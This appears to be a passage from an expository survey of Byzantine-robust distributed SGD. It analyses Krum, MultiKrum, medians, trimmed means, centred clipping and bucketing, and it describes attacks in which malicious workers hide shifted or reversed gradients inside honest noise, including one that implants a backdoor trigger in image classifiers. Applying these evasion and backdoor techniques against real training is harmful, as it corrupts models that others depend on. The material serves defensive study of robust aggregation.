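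‖F − ḡ_H‖² ≤ (1 + √2)² · (n − b)/(n − 2b) · V.

Krum is therefore κ-robust with κ ≈ 5.83(n − b)/(n − 2b). Because V is at most σ² on average, ‖E[F] − g‖ ≤ √κ·σ. This bound closes the gap, and √κ can replace η in the noise condition. For 25 workers and five attackers, √κ is 2.8 instead of 11.3. Applying the same argument with the original number of neighbours gives a denominator of n − 2b − 1 and a √κ of 2.9. Unlike η, √κ does not grow with n when the fraction of attackers is fixed.

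The newer bound also helps answer whether n > 2b + 2 is necessary, which Blanchard and colleagues left open. An honest majority is enough if the score includes one extra neighbour.

Bareilles and colleagues also constructed an input on which Krum does badly, showing that κ is at least 1.5 for 25 workers and five attackers. The upper bound is 7.8, so the true multiplier √κ lies between 1.2 and 2.8.

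### MultiKrum

Krum keeps only one vector, so its output has the noise of a single worker even when nobody attacks. One reviewer of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, objected that Krum performed much worse than simple averaging in the paper's experiments without attackers. MultiKrum reduces this noise by averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores.

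Blanchard and colleagues had suggested a slower variant that runs Krum m times and removes the chosen vector each time. They sketched a proof that it is resilient with the same η when n is large, but left open whether the faster version is resilient too. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues built the training system *AGGREGATHOR* (2019) on the faster version. In their *Supplementary proofs*, they argue that each of the m chosen vectors lies, on average, in a cone around the true gradient, and that averaging vectors in a cone gives another vector in the cone. Their proof starts with the same step as the 2017 one, so it has the same gap. The η in their lemma is also smaller than the one their proof gives, 10.1 against 11.3 in the running example.

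Bareilles and colleagues proved that MultiKrum is κ-robust. With n = 25 workers, b = 5 attackers and m = n − b, κ is between 1.3 and 4.4, compared with 1.5 to 7.8 for Krum. A small m does not improve their upper bound. When attackers are rare, the bound starts to fall only once m exceeds about 17% of n.

### How large the batches must be

Workers can meet the noise condition by averaging more examples. If the gradient of one example has standard deviation 1, the average over a batch of s examples has standard deviation 1/√s. When the true gradient has length 0.1, the condition with η = 11.3 becomes 11.3/√s < 0.1, so each worker needs about 12,700 examples per round, or about 317,000 across all 25 workers. When the gradient halves to 0.05, each worker needs four times as many, about 51,000.

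The table gives the batch that each worker needs when the gradient has length 0.1, with m = n − b for MultiKrum.

| Workers | Attackers | η | Batch for Krum, using η | Batch for Krum, using √κ | Batch for MultiKrum, using √κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 7.2 | 5,200 | 610 | 180 |
| 25 | 5 | 11.3 | 12,700 | 780 | 440 |
| 25 | 11 | 58.6 | 344,000 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 100 | 20 | 36.1 | 130,000 | 780 | 440 |

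Much of the original requirement therefore came from the proof. The second and fourth rows show that when the number of workers quadruples and the fraction of attackers stays the same, each worker needs batches ten times larger with η, but no larger with √κ. In every column, the required batch size still grows in proportion to 1/‖g‖².

On a finite data set, the batch never needs to grow larger than the data set itself. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training examples. The required batch reaches that size when the gradient falls to 0.046 with η = 11.3, or to 0.011 with √κ = 2.8. From then on, each worker might as well compute the full gradient, which makes majority voting possible if all the workers hold the same data.

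Large batches keep the best possible scaling with the target accuracy but lose the benefit of many workers. For Krum with 25 workers, five attackers and step size 1/L, the inequality for arbitrary update vectors guarantees an average squared gradient norm of at most ε² after 4LΔ/ε² rounds, with about 18σ²/ε² examples per worker in each round. Every worker then processes about 73LΔσ²/ε⁴ examples, whereas a single trusted machine running ordinary SGD needs 8LΔσ²/ε⁴. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that Krum is slower than one trusted machine, but they give no reason to expect it to be faster. Extra workers do not help because the requirement applies to each worker's own noise, not to the noise of their average.

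### The five conditions for convergence

The convergence proposition of Blanchard and colleagues has a strong conclusion: the gradient ∇f(xₜ) tends to zero almost surely, and not just on average over the run. It assumes the following:

1. The loss f is never negative and has three continuous derivatives.
2. The step sizes γₜ add up to infinity, but their squares do not.
3. Honest gradients are unbiased, and for r = 2, 3 and 4 their moments satisfy E‖G‖ʳ ≤ Aᵣ + Bᵣ‖x‖ʳ for some constants Aᵣ and Bᵣ.
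4. For some fixed angle α < 90°, η(n, b)σ(x) ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖ sin α *for all x*, where σ(x) is the standard deviation of an honest gradient at x.
5. Far enough from the origin, the gradient is longer than some positive constant, and its angle to x is at most some β < 90° − α.

Condition 5 stops the attackers from driving the parameters to infinity. Far out, the gradient points roughly away from the origin, so a step against it moves the parameters back toward the origin, even after the attackers have turned it by up to α. Many networks violate the first or the last condition. ReLU activations violate the first because they have a kink, which leaves the loss without even a continuous first derivative. *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Roberts and Smyth, 2022) notes that condition 5 excludes networks with softmax activations, because their loss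 flattens out far from the origin.

Condition 4 is the most restrictive. At a stationary point its right-hand side is zero, so σ(x) must be zero too. Every honest worker must then return the zero vector, whichever examples it draws.

Very simple problems fail this test. Suppose the model is a single number x, the data are the two points 0 and 2, and the loss of a point a is (x − a)²/2. The average loss is smallest at x = 1, where one point has gradient +1 and the other −1. The noise there has standard deviation 1, and averaging over a batch of randomly drawn points does not bring it to zero, however large the batch is.

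The condition can hold when the noise shrinks with the gradient, as in the earlier example where f(x) = x²/2 and the stochastic gradient is 0 or 2x with equal probability. The standard deviation in that example equals the length of the gradient, so any fixed batch of more than η² examples satisfies condition 4 everywhere. With 25 workers and five attackers, that means at least 127 examples. A neural network large enough to fit every training example perfectly resembles this case near a perfect fit, because the gradient of each example approaches zero there. But the condition also has to hold at every saddle point and every poor local minimum, where the gradients of individual examples still point in different directions.

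### Convergence to an almost flat region

Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient vanishes near minima and saddle points, and that attackers can exploit the noise wherever ‖∇f‖ < ησ. They therefore suggest reading the proposition as a weaker claim, that the parameters almost surely reach a region where ‖∇f‖ ≤ ησ and the loss surface is "almost flat".

The proposition does not prove this interpretation, since it assumes condition 4 at every x, including points inside the flat region. But a version of the interpretation follows from the κ-robustness of Krum. Inserting the κ-robustness bound into the inequality for arbitrary update vectors shows that, for 25 workers and five attackers, the average squared gradient norm eventually falls to at most about 9σ², which corresponds to a gradient of length 3σ. The almost flat region is therefore another description of the error floor.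 The result concerns the average over the run, not almost sure convergence, but it needs only L-smoothness, a lower bound on f, and unbiased, independent honest gradients with bounded variance.

A guarantee that the model reaches an "almost flat" point limits the slope of the loss surface but not the loss itself. Suppose the surface has a long incline with slope 0.05, and the noise is large enough for the attackers to reverse the updates there. They can then push the model up the incline for as long as it lasts. The guarantee still holds because the gradient stays small, even though the loss rises.

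### Simpler conditions on the loss

Roberts and Smyth replaced most of the five conditions with standard ones. The loss only has to be L-smooth and bounded below, so condition 5 disappears. The noise condition involves only the second moment:

E‖G‖² ≤ 2A(f(x) − f*) + B‖∇f(x)‖² + C.

The constant C allows honest gradients to be noisy even at a stationary point, but the gradient then converges to zero in expectation instead of almost surely. Roberts and Smyth also give a convergence rate, which the 2017 analysis lacks. If the step size in round k is proportional to 1/kᵖ, with p between 1/2 and 1, the smallest expected gradient norm in K rounds falls in proportion to 1/K^((1−p)/2). With p = 0.6, halving this norm takes 32 times as many rounds. As p approaches 1/2, the factor approaches 16, as in ordinary SGD.

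However, the theorem assumes that the aggregation rule is (α, b)-resilient in every round. For Krum, the known proofs establish this only where the gradient exceeds a multiple of the noise. The theorem therefore still assumes Condition 4, but indirectly, through its requirement on the rule. Roberts and Smyth say that Krum and the geometric median both need a condition of this kind.

No memoryless rule can remove this difficulty in general. If one were resilient on every smooth problem with bounded variance, the theorem would guarantee that its gradients converge to zero. But Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every memoryless rule has an error floor on some problem with bounded variance.

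### The noise condition in real training

The ratio of σ to ‖∇f‖, often called the variance-to-norm ratio, is easy to estimate in a trial run without attackers. If two honest workers compute independent gradients g₁ and g₂ at the same point with the same noise level, then E‖g₁ − g₂‖² = 2σ² and E⟨g₁, g₂⟩ = ‖∇f‖². Averaging ‖g₁ − g₂‖² and ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ over many pairs estimates the ratio, and multiplying it by η or √κ shows whether the condition holds. The server can't do this reliably during an attack because it doesn't know which workers are honest.

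A reviewer of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* asked why the honest workers in the original Krum experiments averaged only three examples each. With 25 workers, five of them attackers, a batch of three would satisfy the condition with η only if the standard deviation of a single example's gradient were below 15% of the gradient's length. Even with √κ in place of η, it would have to be below 62%. Nearly all examples would need gradients pointing in similar directions, which is implausible late in training. However, another reviewer observed that Krum did much better than averaging as the number of attackers grew. Violating the condition removes the guarantee, but training is harmed only if the attack is a suitable one.

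El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, report that two recent attacks of this kind often kept models from fitting even their training data, despite state-of-the-art defences. They identify the need for a low variance-to-norm ratio as the defences' main weakness. To test this, they lowered the ratio by moving momentum from the server to the workers. They compared 736 training configurations, covering both attacks and six defences, and ran each five times.

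They focused on cases where an attack had reduced the best accuracy by at least 20%. Lowering the ratio improved the best accuracy in all of these cases and recovered at least 20% in more than 60% of them. The method increases the variance, and it lowers the ratio only because the length of the vectors grows more. This supports the view that the size of the noise relative to the gradient is what matters, although momentum also changes training in other ways.

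Guerraoui later criticised the assumption with Farhadkhani and other colleagues. In a presentation of *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), they listed "vanishing uncertainty" among the non-standard assumptions of earlier work, and in the paper's abstract they called the assumptions behind earlier defences "quite unrealistic, i.e., often violated in practice".

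## The shape of the noise and the bias of medians

Krum's original guarantee requires noise that is small relative to the gradient. If the variance is merely bounded, Krum and several other robust rules can fail even when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues call such rules "middle-seekers" because they output a central value and discount values far from it. The average of honest gradients is unbiased whatever the shape of the noise, but a central value is unbiased only if the noise is balanced around its mean, which bounded variance does not ensure.

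### Medians and trimmed means

Besides Krum, the most common robust rules are these:

- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of the n reported values separately in each coordinate.
- The *trimmed mean* drops the b largest and b smallest values in each coordinate and averages the other n − 2b.
- The *geometric median* is the point whose distances to the n vectors have the smallest sum. (Squaring the distances first would give the mean.)

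In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median. In the earlier example with seven workers, the honest reports were 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, and the attackers sent 17.5 and 100. The median is 1.3. The trimmed mean is also 1.3, the average of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6.

In higher dimensions, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median can differ. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the mean and the geometric median are both (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two of the three values in every coordinate are zero. Training therefore stops, even though every worker sent a gradient of length 1.

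Statisticians have traditionally judged such rules by their breakdown point, the fraction of bad values at which the output can become arbitrarily large. The median's breakdown point is one half, the highest possible. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that statisticians in this tradition required only a bounded output and paid little attention to its accuracy. Accuracy also matters for SGD because it applies the rule thousands of times, so a small consistent error determines where it ends up.

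### Coin-toss noise

In the simplest counterexample of Karimireddy and colleagues, the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With an odd number of workers, the median is always +1 or −1, and so is Krum's output. The error therefore has size 1 regardless of the number of workers n, whereas the variance of the average is 1/n.

The noise in this example is symmetric, so the median is +1 as often as −1 and remains unbiased. SGD with the median therefore converges with small steps, as in the standard proof, but no faster than with a single worker, so the other workers' computation is wasted.

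Skewed noise can bias the median even when its mean is zero. Let the noise be +1.5 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6. Its mean is zero and its variance is 1.5, but most workers report a value that is too low. With 17 workers the median is on average 0.50 below the true gradient, and with 101 workers it is 0.95 below. The bias grows with the number of workers because a majority of low values becomes more likely.

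### Skewed noise

Noise with a single peak can cause the same problem. Karimireddy and colleagues use the density 3x⁻⁴ on x ≥ 1, which falls from its peak at 1 and has a long tail to the right. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. The probability of a value above x is x⁻³, so the median is 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

To turn this into a training problem, suppose the model is a single number x, the data points a follow this density, and the loss of a data point is (x − a)²/2. Each worker draws one point and reports the gradient x − a. The average loss is smallest at x = 1.5, and ordinary SGD goes there. If the server instead takes the median of the reports from very many workers, its update is x − 1.26, so the model stops at 1.26, where the true gradient is −0.24. The squared gradient norm stays at 0.058 regardless of the step size or how long training runs.

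A single worker has no such bias, since the median of one report is the report itself. The median of the sampled points averages 1.35 with three workers and 1.28 with 17.

The other rules have similar trouble if the server allows for attackers when there are none. The table shows where the model stops when the server allows for 20% attackers and there are very many workers, all of them honest.

| Rule | Model stops at | Squared gradient there |
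|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.50 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.30 | 0.040 |
| Median | 1.26 | 0.058 |
| Krum | 1.23 | 0.071 |

The trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest fifths of the values, but the highest fifth lies much farther from the mean than the lowest. Krum in effect ignores the farthest fifth, all of which is in the right-hand tail.

Karimireddy and colleagues draw the general conclusion in a theorem. There are simple convex problems with bounded variance on which ordinary distributed SGD converges, while the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum almost surely do not converge to the optimum, for any number of workers and without a single attacker. ("Any number" has to mean at least three, since with one worker every rule returns that worker's gradient.)

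### The assumption behind medians

Middle-seeking rules thus rely on the noise being roughly symmetric with a single peak near its mean, which bounded variance does not guarantee. SGD converges only if the median is unbiased, which symmetry ensures. Adding workers speeds SGD up only if the median also becomes more accurate, which the peak ensures. Fair coin-toss noise is symmetric but has no peak near its mean, while the density 3x⁻⁴ has a peak but is skewed.

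Normal noise has both. For large n, the median of n normal values has a variance about 57% larger than their average does, but it is unbiased and its variance falls in proportion to 1/n. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that medians and Krum may suffice for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly normal. They advise caution with small batches, imbalanced data sets and language tasks.

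Bounded variance limits the bias of the coordinate-wise median. A distribution's median is never more than one standard deviation from its mean, so with many honest workers the squared bias, summed over all coordinates, is at most σ². Noise that takes two values with almost equal probability comes close to this limit.

Larger batches greatly reduce the median's bias from skewed noise, because averages of many samples are closer to normal. Take exponential noise with standard deviation 1, whose median lies 0.31 below its mean. If each worker averages ten samples, the difference falls to 0.033. The variance falls tenfold, but the squared bias falls about 85-fold. In general, if the noise has a finite third moment, the bias of the median falls roughly in proportion to 1/s for batches of s samples, and its square in proportion to 1/s². The bound κσ² on the error floor falls more slowly, in proportion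 to 1/s. The faster improvement applies only to the bias that comes from skewness, not to the bias that attackers introduce.

### An imbalanced data set

Karimireddy and colleagues also produced the failure on real images. They removed examples from MNIST so that each of the ten classes had half as many as the one before, and did the same to the test set. They then shuffled the data and divided them among 16 workers, so the workers' data had the same distribution. All 16 workers were honest, and each computed its gradient from a single image.

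With the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, accuracy stopped at about 75%. The two largest classes make up 75% of the data, and the models had learned only those two. On a test set with classes of equal size, a model that recognises only two of the ten digits would score 20%.

Gradients from the same class resemble each other far more than gradients from different classes. In a typical round, eight of the 16 workers draw the largest class, four the second and two the third, so the centre of the reports lies among the large classes. A rough calculation, which ignores the overlap between real gradients from different classes, shows why the cut-off falls after the second class. If only one class's images affect a weight, the coordinate-wise median can move that weight only when at least half the workers draw that class. This happens for the second class in 2.7% of rounds,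 or about 22 of the experiment's 800 rounds. For the third class it happens in 0.03% of rounds, so most likely never during the experiment.

The trimmed mean had no such ceiling, but this is little evidence in its favour. The number of values it removed matched the number of attackers, which was zero, so it was the same as the average. A server that prepared for three attackers would remove the three highest and three lowest of the 16 values in each coordinate, and would often discard everything that the third class contributes.

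The failure depends on the tiny batches. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) note in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that larger batches easily overcome it when all workers draw from the same distribution. In their test on imbalanced MNIST, with 20 honest workers and identically distributed data, the coordinate-wise median reached 97.7% accuracy, Krum 98.0% and the geometric median 98.6%, against 98.8% for averaging. Larger batches do not help in the same way when the workers' data differ.

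### Two definitions of a good rule

The counterexamples led Karimireddy and colleagues to define robustness by accuracy as well as by breakdown point. Suppose at most a fraction δ of the workers are Byzantine, and the honest vectors are independent with E‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² ≤ ρ² for every honest pair. (For gradients with variance at most σ², ρ² = 2σ² will do.) A rule with output m is (δ_max, c)-robust if, for every δ ≤ δ_max,

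E‖m − ḡ_H‖² ≤ cδρ²,

where ḡ_H is the honest average. If δ = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so the rule must return the exact average. No median does this.

The κ-robustness condition from *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) is more lenient than the (δ_max, c) condition in one respect: it allows κ to stay positive when b = 0, so it permits a bias without attackers. But it is also stricter, because it must hold for every possible set of input vectors, while the (δ_max, c) condition concerns an average over random ones.

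For independent honest vectors, the expected spread is at most ρ²/2, so a κ-robust rule has an expected squared error of at most κρ²/2. This satisfies the (δ_max, c) condition if κ ≤ 2cδ. A rule therefore meets both conditions if its κ shrinks in proportion to the fraction of attackers. Allouah and colleagues show that the trimmed mean has this property as long as attackers stay clearly below half, whereas the κ they give for Krum and both medians stays near a constant.

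One set of inputs is enough to prove the lower bound κ ≥ b/(n − 2b) for every rule. Let n − b workers send 0 and b workers send 1.

1. The honest workers may be exactly those that sent 0. Their spread is then zero, so a κ-robust rule must output 0.
2. The b workers that sent 1 may instead be honest, along with n − 2b of the others. The honest average is then b/(n − b), and the spread is b(n − 2b)/(n − b)².
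3. The output is still 0, so the squared error is b²/(n − b)². Dividing it by the spread gives b/(n − 2b).

With 17 workers and four attackers, the minimum is 4/9, or about 0.44. The next table compares it with known bounds for actual rules with 17 workers. The upper bounds come from Allouah and colleagues, except the one for Krum, which is an improved bound from Bareilles and colleagues.

| κ with 17 workers | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 4 |
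|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | 0 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Trimmed mean, at most | 0 | 0.43 | 3.9 |
| Both medians, at most | 4.0 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Krum, at most | 5.8 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Both medians and Krum, at least | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The last row shows that the bias without attackers is real, not an artefact of loose proofs. The row uses an input that Bareilles and colleagues constructed for Krum and that also biases the medians. Nine workers send 0 and eight send 1, so the rule outputs 0. If all 17 are honest, their average is 0.47, and the squared error is 0.89 times the spread. For the coordinate-wise median with b = 0, the true κ lies between 0.89 and 1, because the median of a set of numbers is at most one standard deviation from their mean.

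In both definitions, b or δ is the number or fraction of attackers the server is set up to tolerate, which may exceed what is actually present. A (δ_max, c)-robust rule returns the exact average only if the server sets δ to zero, which assumes there are no attackers. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues treat δ as a choice of how hard an attack should be. They suggest values of 0.05 to 0.1 where few attackers are likely, and recommend that anyone who claims robustness state the δ they used.

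A rule whose κ stays constant can still be useful if the honest vectors move closer together, as they do with worker momentum. Farhadkhani and colleagues used worker momentum to prove convergence for both medians and a variant of Krum. But when attackers are few, their bounds for these rules do not improve as workers are added, unlike their bound for the trimmed mean. They attribute this to the fact that the median-like rules have no averaging step.

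### The error no single round can avoid

The (δ_max, c) condition allows an error of order δρ², which does not shrink as honest workers are added. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule using only one round of vectors can do better in general. Their proof compares two situations that look the same to the server.

In the first situation, every worker is honest and reports σ√(2/δ) with probability δ/2 and 0 otherwise. The variance is just below σ², and the true gradient is the mean, σ√(δ/2).

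In the second situation, the true gradient is 0 and every honest worker reports exactly 0. The attackers are a random subset of the workers, and they send σ√(2/δ) as many times as that value would have occurred by chance in the first situation.

1. In the first situation, the number of large reports is δn/2 on average. By Markov's inequality, it is at most δn at least half the time, and then there are enough attackers to reproduce it.
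2. Whenever they can, the server receives the same mixture of reports in both situations and has to give the same output.
3. The two true gradients differ by σ√(δ/2), so no output can be close to both. In at least one of the situations, the expected squared error is at least δσ²/16.

The theorem states the bound as δρ², but the proof establishes it only up to a constant factor.

For example, let σ = 1 and δ = 0.1, and suppose that five of 100 workers report 4.5 while the rest report 0. Either all the workers are honest and the true gradient is about 0.22, or those five are attackers and it is 0. The median is 0, which is off by 0.22 in the first case, while the average is about 0.22, which is off by the same amount in the second. An estimate of 0.11, halfway between the two, is off by 0.11 in both cases, and the error would be the same if 50 of 1,000 workers reported 4.5.

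The construction relies on rare, large honest values, so under stronger conditions on the noise the error can fall below the bound. If every honest vector has length at most ρ, the server can shorten all longer vectors to length ρ before averaging. The attackers can then shift the average by about δρ, so the squared error they cause is of order δ²ρ² instead of δρ². With δ = 0.1, this is ten times smaller.

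### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues developed this idea into a rule that needs only bounded variance. *Centred clipping* starts from a reference point v, by default the server's output from the previous round, and limits how far any one vector can pull the result away from it:

1. For each worker, the server computes the difference gᵢ − v.
2. If the difference is longer than a radius τ, the server shortens it to length τ.
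3. It averages the n differences and adds the result to v.

The server can repeat these steps from the new point. In the example with seven workers, v = 1.0 and τ = 1 give the differences −0.6, −0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.6 for the honest workers and 1 for each attacker. Their average is 0.31, so the output is 1.31. The output would be the same if each attacker sent a million.

The proof splits the error into three parts. The estimates below assume that v is within about ρ of the true gradient and leave out constant factors.

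- *Clipping bias.* The server sometimes shortens honest vectors too. Shortening moves a vector at distance r > τ by less than r, which is less than r²/τ. The average shift is therefore at most about ρ²/τ, and its square at most ρ⁴/τ².
- *Honest variance.* Clipping does not increase the variance of the honest vectors, so their average contributes at most about ρ²/n. With at least one attacker, 1/n ≤ δ, and this is at most δρ².
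- *Attacker pull.* A fraction δ of the vectors can each pull by up to about τ, which contributes δ²τ².

A larger radius reduces the clipping bias but increases the attackers' pull. The two are equal at τ = ρ/√δ, where each is δρ². All three parts are then of order δρ², which matches the lower bound. With ρ² = 2σ², this radius equals the large value σ√(2/δ) in the lower-bound construction. Clipping at that radius leaves honest reports of this size almost intact, but it also lets attackers send reports equally large. If δ = 0, the radius is infinite and the rule becomes the average.

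On the density 3x⁻⁴, centred clipping with the radius for 20% attackers stops at 1.47, where the squared gradient is 0.0008. The median's error floor is about 70 times higher because the median does not depend on how far away a value is, whereas a clipped vector still contributes a pull of length τ.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than this example. It holds only when at most 10% of workers are attackers, and its constant c is 4,000. At δ = 0.1 it therefore bounds the squared error only by 800σ², while a single honest worker's gradient has a squared error of at most σ². Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and with a good starting point their proof gives a constant of about 30. The variance estimate requires v to be independent of the vectors being clipped, so the proof uses two thirds of the workers to find a starting point and the remaining third for the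 last step, a split that Karimireddy and colleagues consider a technicality.

Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the correct radius depends on σ and on the error of the starting point, and in practice the server usually knows neither. Medians don't need this information. In experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues, final accuracy changed little as the radius varied from 0.1 to 1,000. That is reassuring for the tasks they tried, but a determined attacker could exploit a radius as large as 1,000.

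### Averaging small groups first

Another repair keeps the median and changes the shape of the noise. In *bucketing*, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed mainly for workers whose data differ, the server randomly divides the n vectors into groups of s, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. For honest workers, this has the same effect as larger batches. The group averages have variance σ²/s and a distribution closer to normal, so their median is less biased.

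But grouping lowers the number of attackers the server can withstand, because one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. With 20 workers, the median can withstand nine attackers. Groups of two give ten averages, and five attackers can corrupt half of them, so the server can withstand only four. In general, with groups of s workers, the fraction of attackers has to stay below 1/(2s). The table shows the trade-off for exponential noise with standard deviation 1 and many workers.

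| Group size s | Bias of the median without attackers | Attackers must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.066 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.033 | 5% |

If a rule tolerates a fraction δ_max of corrupted inputs and the expected fraction of attackers is δ, the groups can have about s = δ_max/δ members. A rule with constant κ then has an error of order κρ²/s = κδρ²/δ_max, which is proportional to δ, as the (δ_max, c) condition requires. As δ approaches zero, the groups grow until one group contains every input, and the rule becomes the average. Karimireddy and colleagues used this argument to prove that Krum and both medians, which fail the condition by themselves, satisfy it after bucketing.

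Allouah and colleagues object that random grouping reduces the spread only on average, so an unlucky division can leave the rule vulnerable. Their alternative, *nearest-neighbour mixing*, replaces each vector with the average of the n − b vectors closest to it, itself included. It is deterministic and works for any number of attackers below half the workers, but the server must compare every pair of vectors. If the original rule is κ-robust, the combination has a coefficient of at most 8b(κ + 1)/(n − b). For the geometric median with 17 workers and one attacker, this lowers the guaranteed κ from 4.6 to 2.8. With four attackers it raises it from 8.3 to 23, so the bound guarantees an improvement only when attackers are rare.

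Workers with spare computing power can use larger batches to get the benefit of bucketing without its drawback, because the server still receives n separate vectors. With either method, attackers can still cause an error of order δσ² in a single round, where σ² is the variance for the batch size in use, and they can push in the same direction round after round.

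## Attacks hidden inside the honest variance

The server has to tolerate as much disagreement as honest workers produce, so in every round each attacker can place its vector some fraction of the standard deviation σ away from the honest average and still look ordinary. Two attacks from 2019 exploit this. One shifts the average by a small multiple of the noise, and the other reverses the direction of the update.

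*Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) notes that when honest gradients vary less, the same attack leaves the geometric median closer to the true mean.

### Shifting the average

In the attack of Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, all attackers send the same vector v, with coordinates

vⱼ = ḡⱼ − zσⱼ.

Here ḡⱼ is the average of the honest reports in coordinate j, σⱼ is their standard deviation, and z is a number the attackers choose. A plus sign works equally well. Since the σⱼ² add up to σ², the whole shift has length zσ.

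Against a median or trimmed mean, the attackers want the largest z at which their own value is still likely to be the median:

1. A majority of the n workers consists of ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 workers.
2. The attackers supply b of these, so they need q = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 − b honest workers whose reports lie even further out than their own.
3. If the noise is normal with distribution function Φ, a fraction 1 − Φ(z) of the honest reports lies more than z standard deviations out on one side. Setting this fraction equal to q/h gives Φ(z) = (h − q)/h.

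If five of 25 workers are attackers, they need eight of the 20 honest workers to form a majority of 13. Then Φ(z) = 12/20 and z ≈ 0.25. With eleven attackers, they need only two of the 14 honest workers, and z rises to 1.07.

The preprint by Baruch and colleagues divides by n instead of h, which gives Φ(z) = 17/25 and z ≈ 0.47 for five attackers. But only the honest reports follow the normal distribution, so about six of them lie beyond 0.47, fewer than the eight the attack needs. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) restated the formula with h, and Karimireddy and colleagues use that version.

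The table shows how far five attackers among 25 workers move three rules on average, for normal noise and in units of σⱼ.

| Distance of the attackers' value from the honest average | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Very large | Unlimited | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Attackers who stay at 0.25 still shift the median by more than half the maximum possible. Small values affect the plain average less than they affect the other aggregation rules, although a single large value can ruin it.

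Krum is even more vulnerable, because in high dimensions the shifted vector is more central than any honest one. Honest vectors lie about σ from their average and √2·σ from each other, while the attackers' vector lies only 0.25σ from the average. Its squared distance to an honest vector is about 1.06σ², compared with 2σ² between two honest vectors. When each score sums the squared distances to 18 neighbours, an attacker scores about 15σ² and an honest worker about 31σ², so Krum chooses the attacker, and it would do so even if there were only one.

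The attackers can estimate the average and standard deviations of the honest vectors without seeing them, by computing correct gradients on their own machines. With five machines, the estimated average is off by about 0.45σ, which is more than the shift. However, this error changes at random from round to round, while the shift always points the same way.

### What the shift did to trained models

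Baruch and colleagues first measured how large a shift a network can tolerate. They trained networks with 51 workers and no defence, and shifted all 51 workers' vectors by z standard deviations.

| Best accuracy | z = 0 | z = 0.5 | z = 1 | z = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

They then let 20% of the workers attack the CIFAR-10 model with z = 1. Accuracy fell by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with a trimmed mean, 66% with Krum, and 52% with Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of vectors and then takes their trimmed mean. These falls must be relative to the original 59.6%, so accuracy with Krum ended near 20%. Shifting every worker by the same amount gives almost exactly that accuracy, as one would expect if Krum chose an attacker's vector in nearly every round. When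 only 5% of the workers attacked, accuracy with Krum still fell by a third.

These shifts were larger than the formula allows, which for 51 workers and ten attackers is z ≈ 0.28, or 0.49 in the preprint's version. The experiments therefore show that the rules fail against moderate shifts, but not that an attacker who stayed within the formula's limit would do as much damage.

In another experiment, the attackers did stay within the range, with 12 of the 51 workers using shifts of at most z = 0.2 to implant a backdoor. The backdoor was meant to make the model assign any image with a bright square in one corner to a class the attackers chose. On MNIST with a trimmed mean, it worked on 100% of marked images, and accuracy on ordinary images was 95.3%, compared with 96.1% without the attack. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 81% of marked images, and accuracy on ordinary images was 55.6%. Attackers who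 stay within the range can therefore still choose among models that all look well trained.

### Reversing the update

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, begin with a weakness in guarantees that only bound the distance between the server's update and the true gradient. Once the gradient is shorter than that distance, the update can point uphill. To bring this about, all their attackers send

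v = −εḡ_H, with ε > 0,

where ḡ_H is the average of the honest vectors. The aim is to make the inner product ⟨∇f, E[F]⟩ negative, where F is the server's update.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both attacks as ḡ_H + ζa, where ḡ_H is the average of the honest gradients. Baruch and colleagues set a to minus the vector of standard deviations, while Xie and colleagues set a to −ḡ_H and ζ to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, this second attack reverses the average by shifting it a distance of 1.1‖ḡ_H‖. The shift fits within the allowance of 0.25σ once ‖ḡ_H‖ falls below about 0.23σ. Because ‖ḡ_H‖ shrinks as training succeeds, the reversal gets easier to hide.

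Plain averaging resists small values of ε. Its output is (h − εb)/n times the honest average ḡ_H. With five attackers among 25 workers and ε = 0.1, the output is 0.78ḡ_H, so training slows but continues in the right direction. These attackers would need ε > 4 to reverse the average.

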